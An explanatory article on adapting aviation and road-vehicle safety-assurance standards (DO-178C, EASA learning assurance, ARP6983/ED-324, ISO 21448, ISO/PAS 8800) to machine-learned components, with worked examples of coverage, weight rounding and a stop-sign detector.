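# Adapting verification and safety-assurance standards to machine-learned systems

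## What do traditional safety standards require, and why does machine learning not fit them?

Safety assurance means showing, before a system goes into service, that its risk is acceptable. In aviation, road vehicles and industrial control, engineers follow published standards that specify how to develop hardware and software and what evidence to keep. They are designed for a process in which one engineer specifies what a program must do, another writes it, and a third checks it against the specification. In machine learning (ML), a training algorithm instead adjusts a model's numerical parameters until its outputs fit a set of examples. Nobody writes down the rules that the finished model follows, so some of the evidence the standards require has nothing to refer to.

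DO-178C governs airborne software. RTCA, an American standards organisation, publishes it, and EUROCAE, the European body for aviation equipment, issues it as ED-12C. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) and the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) both accept it as a way to show that software meets their rules. ARP4754B, from the engineering society SAE International, covers the aircraft and its systems, where the software requirements originate. SAE International's *ARP4754B Clarification Notice* (2026) adds advice on applying it. ISO 26262 covers the functional safety of road vehicles, meaning protection from harm caused by malfunctioning electrical and electronic systems. It is derived from IEC 61508, the general industrial standard for electrical, electronic and programmable electronic safety systems. The second edition of IEC 61508, from 2010, is still in force, and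 The 61508 Association's *Standards Development* page gives early 2027 as the expected date of the third.

All four standards use assurance levels, which require more rigorous work the worse a failure would be. In aviation the levels run from A, for failures that could destroy the aircraft, down to D, for minor ones. ISO 26262 uses Automotive Safety Integrity Levels (ASILs), which run the other way, with D the strictest, and IEC 61508 numbers its levels from 1 to 4, with 4 the strictest. *An Analysis of ISO 26262* (Salay, Queiroz and Czarnecki, 2017) gives error handling in car software as an example. ISO 26262 highly recommends graceful degradation at levels C and D, but highly recommends independent parallel redundancy, a separate channel that does the same job, only at D.

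### The V-model in one small function

Take a cockpit light that warns of low oil pressure in an engine with two pressure sensors. Development starts with hazard analysis. If the light stays dark while the pressure falls, the crew may go on running an engine that is about to fail. The engineers judge how serious that is, assign an assurance level, and write a requirement: the light shall come on within one second when either sensor reads below 25 psi. The design breaks this into smaller, low-level requirements, such as reading each sensor ten times a second and comparing each reading with the limit. A programmer then writes the code, which at its core is two lines:

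`light := off;`
`if p1 < 25 or p2 < 25 then light := on; end if;`

Testers then work back up through the levels, checking the code against the low-level requirements, then the software on its real computer against the high-level requirement, and finally the whole warning system in the aircraft. The process is called the V-model because diagrams of it show specification going down the left side and testing or review going up the right. Trace links connect the levels, so an auditor can start from any line of code and find the requirement it implements, or start from the hazard and find the tests that address it. Developers must explain any line of code that has no corresponding requirement.

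Tests written from requirements leave one question open, though: does the code also do something that nobody asked for? Hayhurst, Veerhusen and colleagues (2001), in *A Practical Tutorial on Modified Condition/Decision Coverage*, explain that the committee behind DO-178B, the edition before DO-178C, adopted structural coverage analysis to close this hole. Structural coverage measures how much of the code the requirements-based tests have exercised. If the tests show that every intended function works, and the coverage analysis shows that they reached all of the code, there is little room left for unintended functions. How fine the measurement must be depends on the level, and DO-178C kept the same scheme:

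| Level | Tests must cover | Structural coverage |
|---|---|---|
| A | High-level and low-level requirements | Statement, decision and modified condition/decision |
| B | High-level and low-level requirements | Statement and decision |
| C | High-level and low-level requirements | Statement |
| D | High-level requirements | None |

The oil-light example shows how the coverage grades differ. One test in which only sensor 1 reads low runs every statement, so it gives full statement coverage. Decision coverage requires the `if` to come out both true and false, which adds a test with both pressures healthy. A program that ignored sensor 2 would still pass both tests. Modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC) requires the tests to show that each condition affects the outcome on its own. This adds a third test, with only sensor 2 low, which the faulty program would fail. For a decision with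 *n* inputs, MC/DC needs at least *n* + 1 tests, while trying every combination needs 2ⁿ. With 36 inputs, those numbers are 37 and about 69 billion, and running all 69 billion tests would take about 22 years at a hundred tests a second.

### How a model gets its behaviour

Most of the literature on certifying ML concerns neural networks that learn from labelled examples. A neural network consists of simple units (neurons), each of which multiplies its inputs by adjustable weights, adds the results and passes the sum through a fixed function. Developers divide their examples into three sets, as *AFE 87 Final Report* (Redman, Ward and Carrico, 2020) describes for aviation readers. They use the training set to adjust the weights. They use the validation set to choose among candidate models and to catch those that have memorised their examples instead of learning a general pattern. They keep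 the test set out of both steps and use it to estimate how well the chosen model performs on new inputs.

Redman and colleagues warn that "validation" means something different in machine learning than in systems engineering. In systems engineering, validation means checking that the requirements are the right ones and verification means checking that the product meets them, but a validation dataset does neither.

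Safety assurance also depends on whether a system keeps learning in service. The FAA's 2024 *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* distinguishes "learned" AI, whose algorithm the designer fixes before use, from "learning" AI, which keeps adapting in operation. A learned model can at least be tested in its final form, whereas a learning model gradually diverges from the version that was tested. Redman and colleagues, whose project brought together Airbus, Boeing, NASA, the FAA and several equipment makers, concluded that the first uses in commercial aviation would be limited to models that do not learn in service. The difficulties below arise even for those models.

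### Where the chain breaks

In the V-model, behaviour is first specified in written requirements. For a learned function, the training set takes over much of that role, and Salay and colleagues point out that such a set is necessarily incomplete. It may also have the fewest examples of the situations that matter most for safety, because dangerous situations are rare in ordinary data. Training does not count as a check either, because it only fits the model to the examples it was given. Their main case is a pedestrian detector. "Identify pedestrians" is a good requirement and traces to an obvious hazard, but nobody can write the next level down, a complete set of rules for what a pedestrian looks like to a camera. Partial rules, such as that a pedestrian is less than nine feet tall, can filter out some false detections but do not add up to a specification. Salay and colleagues use this to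 argue for ML. If people can convey such a category only partly by rules and otherwise by examples, then learning from examples may be the only way to build the function. They argue that the standard should therefore relax its demand for completeness in those cases and keep it everywhere else.

The same break appears in a more recent aircraft example. *Towards Comprehensive Safety Assurance of a DAL A AI/ML-based Runway Alignment System* (Paul, Prince and colleagues, 2026) studies a hypothetical system that uses camera images to keep an aircraft on the runway centre line after touchdown. The network outputs the aircraft's lateral distance from the line and its heading relative to the line. An engineer can write exact requirements for both numbers, but the step from pixels to numbers has no requirements of its own.

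Traceability fails for a related reason. Developers can print out every weight in a network, but as Redman and colleagues observe, the list does not describe the intended behaviour. Cofer (2023), in *Next Steps for Trustworthy Machine Learning*, calls the traceability objectives irrelevant because no layer, neuron, weight or individual line of the code that runs the network represents a design choice that someone made to satisfy a particular requirement. Even if an analyst found a neuron that seemed to serve one requirement, retraining might break the link. Salay and colleagues note that training the same model twice on the same data can produce two networks that behave alike but differ widely inside.

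The failure of structural coverage is easiest to see with numbers. Suppose a small network replaces the two lines of code for the oil light. Let *x*₁ and *x*₂ be the amounts by which each sensor reads below 25 psi, negative when the pressure is healthy. The network has two neurons and an output:

*h*₁ = max(0, 0.6*x*₁ + 0.4*x*₂)
*h*₂ = max(0, 0.4*x*₁ + 0.6*x*₂)
*y* = *h*₁ + *h*₂, and the light comes on if *y* > 0

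Suppose also that the two sensors' readings always rose and fell together in the engine records used for training, and that the network fits those records perfectly. In a test with both sensors 5 psi below the limit, both neurons output 5, *y* is 10, and the light comes on. This one test uses every weight and runs every line of code. A strict assessor might count each "max" as a branch and ask for a test of the other outcome too. In a second test, with both sensors 5 psi above the limit, both neurons output 0 and the light stays off. Each comparison has now gone both ways, and since each contains a single condition, the two tests satisfy even MC/DC, the level A criterion.

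Yet the network is wrong when sensor 1 reads 5 psi below the limit and sensor 2 reads 10 psi above it. The weighted sums are −1 and −4, so both neurons give 0 and the light stays off. In the hand-written program, MC/DC required the test that would have caught a neglected sensor. It requires no such test for the network, because the "or" is no longer a separate piece of structure that a test can miss. It is encoded in the weights, and every input passes through all of them. More generally, Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer note in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* that a single test case can bring a neural network to 100% coverage.

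A tester working from the written requirement would still find this error, since the requirement mentions either sensor. The pedestrian detector has no such check, because a case missing from its training data is also missing from its requirements. Cofer objects that coverage figures do not reveal this gap. Structural coverage was introduced to support the argument that the software contains no unintended behaviour, and it cannot do that here. Running more tests only partly makes up for the loss, because a test set gives a statistical estimate of the error rate and does not show that errors are absent.

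How serious this problem is depends on the assurance level. At level D, DO-178C requires no structural coverage, and Cofer describes the software as a "black box" that must pass tests against its requirements, with very little examination of its internals. A modest network can nearly meet those objectives as written. From level C upwards, the standard explicitly requires the missing evidence.

Conventional practice also assumes that the system in flight matches the one the developers checked. Even conventional software does not guarantee this. Hayhurst and colleagues cite an estimate that tests which run every statement of source code may reach 75% or less of the machine instructions the compiler makes from it, and level A requires extra verification where those instructions do not trace back to the source. The mismatch is greater with ML. Bezzecchi and colleagues describe models that developers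 train on powerful computers, using tools and languages that may be unsuitable for safety-critical equipment, and then convert to run on small avionics processors. Conversion can change the arithmetic, for instance by storing each weight with fewer digits, and an input close to a decision boundary may then fall on the other side. Operating conditions can also change. Redman and colleagues mention scratched lenses, aging sensors, fog and icing, any of which can give a model inputs unlike those it learned from.

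### The gap analyses

Salay and colleagues were among the first to measure how well machine learning fits the text of a safety standard. The software part of ISO 26262 (2011 edition) lists 75 development techniques, and they assessed the 34 that apply to individual software units. About 40% did not apply to an ML component at all, such as the rule against using one variable name for several purposes, which has no meaning for a set of weights. Others needed adapting, such as the walk-through, in which colleagues read the code together. Many carried over unchanged, including tests at boundary values and the deliberate injection of faults. The percentage is only a rough measure of the gap, because it reflects one team's judgement and counts every technique equally. The highly recommended techniques that carried over belonged mostly to the lower ASILs, so the fit was worst where the standard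 is strictest. Salay and colleagues proposed that the standard should state the intent of each technique and let developers choose how to achieve it. They also advised against "end-to-end" designs, in which one network goes straight from sensor data to steering commands, because these leave no separate components to analyse. A follow-up report, *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software* (2018), went through the software part requirement by requirement and drafted additions to fill gaps.

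Aviation reached its own consensus three years later, in SAE International's *Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems* (2021), usually known by its subtitle, *Statement of Concerns*. This gap analysis was the first product of a joint committee on AI that SAE International and EUROCAE had set up in 2019. It reviews the existing standards for aeronautical software, hardware and systems and assesses whether typical ML development is compatible with them. The committee's later presentation, SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), summarises the answer in three contrasts. Conventional engineering starts from knowledge that people put into requirements, while ML starts from data. People design conventional software so that others can read and audit it, but an ML model's design is not directly understandable. Source code traces to functional requirements, but the low-level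 design that a machine produces does not. Bezzecchi and colleagues, summarising the same document, add concerns about whether the training data are sufficient and how a component with probabilistic performance should connect to the deterministic systems around it.

The committee plans to keep the old standards, with ARP4754B above the learned part and DO-178C below it. A new standard, ARP6983/ED-324, goes between them and uses a W-shaped process, which adds a second V for data and training. Two reports that the FAA published in 2026 suggest that new standards are still needed. Paul and colleagues write that existing standards may not be adequate for systems using ML, and *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026) recommends new AI-specific standards and certification processes. The committee had aimed to publish ARP6983/ED-324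 in June 2026, but EUROCAE's *WG-114* page lists it as a draft with a target publication date of 31 December 2026.

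## How does the W-shaped process extend the V-model?

The W-shaped process came out of a joint project between EASA and Daedalean, a Swiss start-up that develops camera-based aids for pilots. Their first report, in 2020, introduced learning assurance, using a visual landing guidance system as its example. Aviation Week's *EASA Teams On First Guidelines For Machine Learning In Aircraft* described the report as the first proposed guidelines for the safety of machine learning in aircraft. A second report, in 2021, developed the later part of the process, in which developers turn a trained model into something that can run on board. EASA then used these ideas in a series of non-binding concept papers, which describe the evidence it expects to ask for. The first appeared in December 2021. Issue 2, from March 2024, sets out the process step by step, with a numbered objective for each thing a developer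 should show.

In that document EASA defines learning assurance as the planned and systematic actions that show, with adequate confidence, that developers have identified and corrected the errors in a data-driven learning process. The result must meet its requirements at a stated level of performance, generalise (perform adequately on unseen data), and be robust. EASA keeps requirements-based assurance for the system as a whole. It replaces the old methods only in the learned layers of the design, where it relies on data quality and checks of the learning process.

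### One V for the trained model, one for the deployed model

In the V-model, the code sits at the bottom, between specification and testing. At that point, an ML project has both a trained model, which exists on the developers' computers, and an inference model, the converted version that runs on the aircraft ("inference" means applying a trained model to new inputs). Each gets its own V. The first goes down from requirements through data to training, then up to a check of the trained model. The second goes down to the conversion of that model, then up through another check to integration.

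EASA draws a dotted line across the W. Engineers use existing methods such as ARP4754B above the line and learning assurance below it. The ML constituent, which is the model and the data processing around it, goes through the W while the system's ordinary components go through a normal V. EASA expects developers to repeat earlier steps often, so the table shows the logical order of the steps, not a timetable.

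| Step | Input | Output | One EASA objective |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requirements and ODD | System requirements and the conditions in which the system will operate | Requirements for the constituent, its ODD and data quality requirements | DA-03: define the ODD parameters and trace them to the system's operating conditions |
| Data management | ODD and data quality requirements | Training, validation and test sets | DM-06: divide the data into three separate sets with the required independence |
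| Training | Training and validation sets, choice of model and algorithm | Trained model and training records | LM-05: document the result of training |
| Checking the trained model | Trained model and test set | Test results and a description of the final model | LM-09: evaluate performance on the test set |
| Conversion | Model description and the limits of the target computer | Inference model | IMP-04: identify each change made after training and validate its effect |
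| Checking again | Inference model and test set | A second set of results, with differences explained | IMP-08: evaluate the inference model on the test set |
| Integration | Inference model, data processing, target computer and sensors | Constituent that meets its requirements | IMP-11: verify the integrated model against requirements |

### From requirements to a trained model

Suppose a company is building a camera system meant to find the runway during day and night approaches and show the pilot where it is. The engineers translate these operating conditions into an ODD for the ML constituent, with parameters such as distance from the runway, time of day and rain. They add others that matter only to the camera, such as brightness, contrast and blur from vibration. EASA allows the ODD to be narrower than the conditions for the whole system. If the company has few usable night images, it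 can restrict the constituent to daylight, but the system must then handle night approaches another way. Occasionally the ODD may be wider, if training on a broader range of conditions improves the model.

The ODD serves some of the same purposes as low-level requirements in ordinary software. Engineers can list the conditions in which the model has to find a runway and later compare the data with the list. EASA wants experts to review the parameters, their ranges and how they depend on one another. In the same step, engineers set data quality requirements and specify how the constituent will detect inputs from outside its ODD. Some requirements emerge only later, from choices about data or models, and have no parent requirement at system level. Developers must pass these back to the safety assessment, because a choice that looks purely technical can affect a hazard.

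Data management covers collecting, labelling and cleaning the data, then dividing it into training, validation and test sets. For the runway camera, labelling might mean marking the corners of the runway in each image. EASA expects developers to check the data against the quality requirements throughout, and for safety-related applications it forbids any test data point from appearing in the training or validation sets. Because consecutive video frames are nearly identical, a sensible developer would also keep all the frames from one landing approach in the same set.

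Before training, the developers write down the type of model, the learning algorithm, the function that scores errors and the performance they expect on each dataset. Setting these expectations in advance makes it harder to adjust them to match the finished model's results. The developers also confirm that the system cannot learn in service, because EASA does not currently accept systems that do. They then train the model repeatedly with changed settings until it performs as expected on the validation set. They keep the curves that show how the error fell, and they provide evidence that someone could reproduce the process.

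Developers use the test set only at this point. The safety assessment uses the measured performance to estimate how often the model will be wrong. Other objectives cover stability under small disturbances, such as sensor noise, and robustness in adverse conditions, such as snow or fog. The robustness tests also include inputs from outside the ODD and "adversarial" inputs, which testers search for because they make the model fail.

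Suppose the runway model fails at this point because it does badly when the sun is low, and the team adds low-sun images and retrains it until it passes. The team has now used the test set to guide development, so the new score probably overstates the model's performance. EASA warns that repeating the test this way may invalidate the test set and force the developers to create a new, independent one. For this company, that could mean paying for another series of flights.

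### Why the model must be verified twice

After the model passes the first check, developers change it before it flies. They first freeze it, which means turning its weights into constants and removing everything used only for training. They often change its file format, and they may change its arithmetic. Then they build it into software or hardware. The older standards apply again at this step, and EASA expects existing guidance on airborne software to cover most of the coding. It notes that current hardware guidance does not address some features of graphics processors, which many networks run on.

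EASA divides changes to a model by their effect. Pruning, which removes weights, can alter a model's behaviour, so developers must treat it as part of training and test the result in the first V. The second V is for changes that preserve behaviour and performance within stated tolerances, and developers must show that a change meets this condition.

Even rounding a network's weights can change its answer. In the small oil-light network from earlier, the first neuron weights the two sensors 0.6 and 0.4, and the second reverses those weights. Suppose sensor 1 reads 5 psi below the limit (*x*₁ = 5) and sensor 2 reads 6 psi above it (*x*₂ = −6). The first neuron gives 3 − 2.4 = 0.6, the second gives 0, and the light correctly comes on. If the onboard processor stores weights only in steps of 0.25, both 0.6 and 0.4 become 0.5, each neuron computes 2.5 − 3 = −0.5, and the light stays off. No real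 project would round this coarsely, but a real network can have millions of weights, and small errors can build up from layer to layer.

The first check, on the trained model, is useful even though only the converted model is deployed. If the only test came at the end, a failure could come from bad learning or bad conversion, and the team would have to convert every retrained model to find out whether the retraining had helped. The trained model also serves as the reference for the converted one. EASA uses the same test set for both checks, so a difference in the results points to the implementation.

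Matching scores don't prove that two versions of the runway model behave the same way, because each could get 9,900 of 10,000 test images right and still fail on different images. To catch such differences, the developers have to compare the outputs image by image, using the tolerances they set before conversion. EASA also asks them to verify that conversion preserved the model's defined properties. It expects this to require specific methods, such as formal methods (which use mathematical proof).

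Engineers then integrate the constituent in two test environments, first on its target computer and then in its subsystem, with realistic connections to the sensors and other parts. A runway model that works perfectly on stored image files could still go wrong in the second environment, for instance if the real camera delivers frames late. Finally, above the dotted line, the engineers verify each of the constituent's requirements in the complete system.

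### Checking that the checks were sufficient

For a learned model, EASA replaces structural coverage with a step called "verification of verification", in which developers confirm that the test set covers the whole operational design domain (ODD) and that their tests cover every requirement. They must also evaluate performance across all pairs of ODD parameters.

Covering the combinations of ranges for each pair of parameters, rather than for all parameters together, keeps the work manageable. An ODD with ten parameters, each split into five ranges, has 5¹⁰, or about 9.8 million, full combinations. The same ODD has only 45 pairs of parameters with 25 combinations each, which makes 1,125 combinations to cover, and a single test covers 45 of them.

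For the oil-light network, pair coverage does better than MC/DC, which was satisfied by two tests in which the sensors agreed. If the two pressures are ODD parameters, each split into "low" and "healthy", pair coverage requires a test with one low and the other healthy. But that test may still miss the error. With sensor 1 at 5 psi below the limit, the network correctly turns the light on when sensor 2 is 2 psi above the limit, but fails when sensor 2 is 10 psi above. So the result depends on how finely the engineers divide the ranges and where in each range they test. Pair coverage can also miss failures that need three conditions together, such as a low sun, a wet runway and worn markings.

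### The ML constituent

In the classic aviation hierarchy, systems consist of software and hardware items. A learned function fits badly at either level. The runway network needs code to crop and scale each image first, and perhaps more code to smooth the results from frame to frame. A requirement about how accurately the system locates the runway applies to the whole chain, and nobody could sensibly divide it between the network and the cropping code. EASA therefore inserted a level between system and item called the AI/ML constituent, a bounded group of items that supports one function and includes at least one item containing an ML model.

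The draft of ED-324/ARP6983, from the joint committee of SAE International and EUROCAE, defines the constituent slightly differently, as one or more models plus the data processing they need to run, treated as a single entity for assurance. It may contain several items, as in EASA's version, or be only part of one item, which would suit a small model inside a larger conventional program. Under both definitions, the boundary of the constituent separates conventional system development from the ML process.

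### What ED-324/ARP6983 will cover

The first issue of the standard covers airborne equipment and air traffic systems, for aircraft with or without a crew. According to the committee's August 2025 presentation of Draft 7, the standard covers only supervised learning, in which a model learns from labelled examples, and the learning must take place offline, before the system enters service. It also stops at level C, so developers cannot use it for a function that needs level A or B according to the hazard assessment. SAE International and EUROCAE present these limits as protection against the uncertainties of a new technology. They plan a second issue for other techniques, such as reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error from rewards.

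For aircraft, EASA sets the same limit as the draft standard. In Issue 2, it says it will initially accept no supervised-learning constituents with items at level A or B. Air traffic systems on the ground use other scales, on which 1 is the strictest level. There the draft standard extends to assurance level 3 and software assurance level 2, both of which Issue 2 excludes. Unless one of the limits changes, a ground system could follow the standard in full once it is published and still fall outside what EASA said in 2024 that it would accept.

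The first issue excludes information security and human factors. The security gap is serious for a learned component, because an attacker who can alter the training data can change the model's behaviour without editing any code. EASA covers deliberate poisoning of datasets separately, in its paper's provisions for organisations.

SAE International and EUROCAE treat a deployed model as software, which is either correct and qualified or incorrect and not qualified. They also write that safety in ML amounts to performance at thresholds and the acceptance of errors. These statements are compatible only if the requirement includes an error rate. A runway model that misses one image in a thousand would then be correct if its requirement allows that many misses. Much of the responsibility then falls to whoever sets the rate at system level.

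Publication has been slow. SAE International's first ballot on the draft closed in April 2025 with about 1,800 comments. That August, EUROCAE's *Open Consultation for ED-324* (2025) invited comments on a draft titled "Process Standard for Development and Certification Approval of Aeronautical Products Implementing AI". The title has since been scaled back to "considerations" for systems "implemented with Machine Learning". In early December 2026 the standard is still a draft, and EUROCAE lists a working-group meeting for 7 December. The standard and a separate report on information security are due at the end of the month. The supporting information, the use cases and a gap analysis on reinforcement learning are due in June 2027, so the first users may have no worked examples for some months.

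### From guidance to proposed rules

EASA has begun to turn its guidance into regulation. On 10 November 2025 it published Notice of Proposed Amendment (NPA) 2025-07, a draft for public comment. According to EASA, the NPA responds to the requirements for high-risk AI systems in the EU's AI Act. It proposes detailed specifications for trustworthy AI that could apply in every branch of aviation. Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation* reports that a second NPA, planned for 2026, would attach this general framework to the rules for each branch. The second NPA does not appear among the recent work that EASA (2026) listed for a conference of Asia-Pacific aviation authorities in September.

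Much of the technical content follows Issue 2. Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*, a trade-press article, quotes EASA as saying that the proposal initially limits how critical an AI system may be and rules out continuous learning in operation. Developers would retrain offline and introduce each new model through a controlled and documented change. They would also have to define the operating conditions, show that their datasets represent those conditions, keep the datasets independent and make the data traceable. The main change is legal. An objective in a concept paper helps a company prepare for talks with EASA, whereas a specification tied to binding rules would be among the requirements it has to meet.

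EASA grades AI systems by their authority, on a scale separate from the assurance levels, and the NPA covers two of its levels. At Level 1 the system assists a person, who makes all the decisions and takes all the actions. At Level 2 the system can choose and carry out actions, but a person oversees it and can override it at any time. EASA (2026) announced that proposed Issue 3 of the concept paper, published on 3 June 2026, goes beyond the NPA by adding Level 3, at which a person may supervise from a distance or be absent. Issue 3 also adds reinforcement learning and symbolic AI, in which a program reasons from an explicit store of facts and rules. Comments on the proposal closed on 12 August.

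These additions change the W itself. *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), a blog post on the opening chapters of Proposed Issue 3, explains that the first V now handles scenarios and knowledge as well as data. A system trained by trial and error has no fixed set of labelled examples to check, so assurance has to examine the situations it trained in. For symbolic AI, assurance examines the knowledge base. EASA renames the unit the "AI constituent" to reflect this wider scope. It also describes the ODD, together with the operating conditions of the whole system, as a "proxy" for traceability. Developers can show that an output arose within the declared conditions, even though they cannot show which rule produced it.

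EASA also proposes to give credit for safety gains. Under Issue 2, developers could not lower the assurance level of any item inside an ML constituent. According to *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm*, Proposed Issue 3 would allow a reduction of one level where an AI system demonstrably makes operations safer overall. An EASA board would have to approve the reduction, and it would never be allowed for the most catastrophic failures. The argument is that certification has traditionally counted the effects of equipment failures but not the accidents that equipment prevents. But a lower level means less evidence about the model, and the claimed benefit depends on the model performing well.

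### Objectives that are hard to check

Completing every step of the W does not by itself show that a model is safe, and some objectives require more than anyone can currently demonstrate. An assessor can determine whether LM-05 is met from the training records. LM-09 requires a measurement, and the result holds only to the extent that the test set resembles real operation. A few objectives have no settled method. EASA concedes in Issue 2 that current technology may not be able to meet some of its objectives.

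EASA reports that the completeness of the data, for example, has to be assessed case by case, with several methods and usually extensive expert judgement, because developers seldom have reliable information on how often each situation occurs in the ODD. Two assessors could disagree about whether a dataset is complete, and the process provides no way to settle the disagreement, whereas two assessors measuring MC/DC on the same tests should get the same result. LM-04 calls for quantifiable bounds on the generalisation gap, but the theoretical bounds for large neural networks are often too loose to be useful. Formal methods could strengthen the evidence on robustness, but so far they seem to work only around particular inputs.

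Besides objecting to the methods, the European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, says in Halldale's article that "black box" systems, whose processing nobody can understand or track, are unsuitable for safety-critical use. Taken literally, that would exclude most deep neural networks, however well they performed in tests. EASA holds that nobody can verify every behaviour of a learned system, so developers should bound the uncertainty and manage what remains. They disagree on whether evidence about a model's data and performance can replace an understanding of how it works.

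EASA has responded to the lack of accepted methods in two ways. First, it limits the criticality of the systems it covers. It excludes levels A and B, partly because the highest levels lack accepted methods, and it limits unsupervised learning, where the generalisation bounds are even less mature, to level D. These limits reduce the danger from weak objectives but don't make the objectives easier to meet. Second, EASA managed a two-year research project, Machine Learning Application Approval (MLEAP), in which Airbus Protect, the French measurement laboratory LNE and the software company Numalis looked for practical methods. EASA's *Artificial Intelligence*, the notice of the project's final report, gives the project's aim as finding concrete means of compliance for learning assurance. The work covered generalisation, robustness and the completeness and representativeness of data, the areas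 in which Issue 2 is weakest.

Researchers at the German Aerospace Center (DLR) have also tried to turn the objectives into a working method. *Formulating a Learning Assurance-Based Framework for AI-Based Systems in Aviation* (Werner, Christensen and colleagues, 2026) develops a framework around learning assurance. An earlier thesis, *Ensuring the Trustworthy Development of AI-Based Applications Compatible to Future EASA Regulations* (Werner, 2025), tested the approach on a system that advises pilots how to avoid a collision. It defines separate ODDs for the system's vertical and horizontal parts, in finer detail than earlier ODDs for the same use, and finds that developers can meet most of the requirements of the EASA objectives considered.

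That is useful evidence that the W is workable, but collision avoidance is a favourable case. The inputs are a handful of numbers, such as the distance and speed of the other aircraft, so engineers can list the ODD parameters and divide each into ranges. In the usual research version, the network also replaces a large lookup table, so testers can look up the correct answer for any entry. The runway-camera network has neither advantage. Its input is an image with perhaps millions of pixels, and EASA says that nobody can codify every background that might appear.

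## How do the standards for road vehicles and industrial equipment adapt?

A car can cause an accident even when every part works as its makers intended. For example, its software may overlook a pedestrian because the camera is facing a low sun. ISO 26262 deals with malfunctions, so it does not cover such accidents. The car industry wrote a separate standard for them, and its approach to learned components builds on both standards.

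### Hazards without a fault

The separate standard is ISO 21448, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO). It defines safety of the intended functionality (SOTIF) as the absence of unreasonable risk from hazards caused by functional insufficiencies. Some insufficiencies are in the specification. For example, engineers might specify stop signs on posts but forget the ones that road workers hold. Others are in performance, as when the specification includes fog but the camera cannot make out a sign in it. ISO's 2019 forerunner, which has the same title, excluded the faults that ISO 26262 covers but included foreseeable misuse, such as a driver who stops watching the road because the car seems to steer well on its own.

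An insufficiency does harm only when a condition such as fog or a low sun exposes it. Engineers who follow ISO 21448 search for these "triggering conditions" and judge whether the system's response to each is acceptable. If a response is unacceptable, ISO (2022) offers four kinds of remedy: modify the system, restrict the function, hand authority to someone else, or address misuse. For a sign detector that fails in fog, the maker could fit a better camera, disable the function in fog, or return control to the driver.

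ISO 21448's focus on performance insufficiencies fits machine learning well, because a trained network that misses a pedestrian usually has an insufficiency of this kind rather than a coding error. But the standard applies only where safety depends on awareness of the surroundings from sensors and the algorithms that process their data, so it would not cover an engine controller that uses AI to improve its performance.

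### What ISO/PAS 8800 adds

ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), does cover that engine controller. It is a Publicly Available Specification, which ISO uses to issue guidance before it has a full standard. It adapts ISO 26262 to malfunctions of AI systems and extends ISO 21448 to their functional insufficiencies. It also analyzes the gaps in ISO 26262 for ML, as Salay and colleagues did in 2017. Its "AI system" corresponds roughly to aviation's ML constituent.

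The function determines how many of the three documents a project needs. *AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles* (2025) examines a model that estimates the charge left in a car's battery. Because the estimator has no complex sensors, ISO 26262 and ISO/PAS 8800 are enough. A camera system also needs ISO 21448.

*The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (2026) describes the AI safety lifecycle in ISO/PAS 8800 as an iterative version of the V-model. Developers start an assurance argument and define safety requirements for the AI system. They then prepare the data, build the model, and verify and validate it. The requirements come partly from the vehicle's safety analysis and partly from insufficiencies that appear later, including on the road. After release, the maker collects field data, periodically re-evaluates the assurance argument, and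 retrains and re-approves the model if necessary.

The data have their own seven-stage lifecycle: safety analysis, requirements, design, implementation, verification, validation and maintenance. In the safety analysis, engineers ask how a flaw in the dataset could cause the AI system to violate a safety requirement. If a lack of foggy images could make the system miss signs, they write a requirement for foggy images and link it to the safety requirement it protects. An auditor can then trace a hazard to a property of the data, but not to a line of code.

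The assurance argument is the part of a safety case that concerns the AI system. ISO relies on it because, according to the introduction to ISO/PAS 8800, applications vary so widely and the technology changes so fast that nobody can write detailed requirements that would make the risk acceptable in every case. Each project therefore has to propose and defend its own targets. This gives car makers more freedom than DO-178C gives aircraft makers. ISO/PAS 8800 also sets no upper limit on the criticality of the systems it covers, whereas EASA excludes levels A and B. However, two companies could defend different thresholds for the same function, and an assessor would have to judge both arguments.

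### The stop-sign example

Hawkins (2025) works through such an argument in *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components*, published by the British Standards Institution (BSI). In the example, an automated car uses a camera to find road signs. Software first cleans up each image and can reject one that is too dark or noisy. A neural network then draws a box around each sign and labels its type. Other software combines the results from many frames and decides how the car should act.

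The analysis begins with the vehicle. A car that misses a stop sign may drive into crossing traffic. One that sees a stop sign where there is none may brake suddenly and get hit from behind, and one that puts a real sign in the wrong place may obey a sign meant for another road. Safety engineers first decide how many missed stop signs per 1,000 miles are acceptable. Then they consider the car's speed, its braking, the camera's frame rate and the number of detections that the decision software needs. Hawkins arrives at three safety requirements (SRs):

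- SR1: detect stop signs on the car's planned path, in their correct location, in 95% of the frames in which one is within 80 metres.
- SR2: where there is no stop sign, avoid a false detection with a probability above 99% per frame.
- SR3: place each sign within 1.2 metres of its true position.

SR2 is less strict than it looks because it allows a camera that takes 30 frames a second to produce a false detection about every three seconds. The later software therefore has to filter out isolated false detections.

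Developers cannot train a network directly on "within 1.2 metres", so Hawkins translates the three requirements into a measure that ML engineers use. The first machine learning requirement (MLR1) is a mean average precision of at least 0.90 for stop signs. The second (MLR2) is that the network maintains this score across stated ranges of rain, fog, glare, ambient light, obscuration and sign damage.

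### Does a score of 0.90 guarantee 95% of frames?

The network gives each detection a confidence score, and developers choose a cut-off below which the system ignores detections. With a lower cut-off, the system finds more of the real signs (higher recall), but a smaller share of its detections is usually correct (lower precision). Average precision is the area under the curve of precision against recall as the cut-off varies, and a perfect score is 1. Mean average precision normally averages this over several classes of object.

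In a hypothetical test of 1,000 frames, each with one stop sign, the network finds 920 of the signs and makes no false detections. Its precision is 1 until recall reaches 0.92, where the precision-recall curve ends, so its average precision is 0.92. The network passes MLR1, but it misses the sign in 80 frames, and SR1 allows only 50.

Raising the threshold to 0.95 would rule out this network but would not solve the problem, because the score covers every possible cut-off and the car uses only one. If the developers choose a high cut-off to prevent false alarms, the car may still miss more than 5% of frames.

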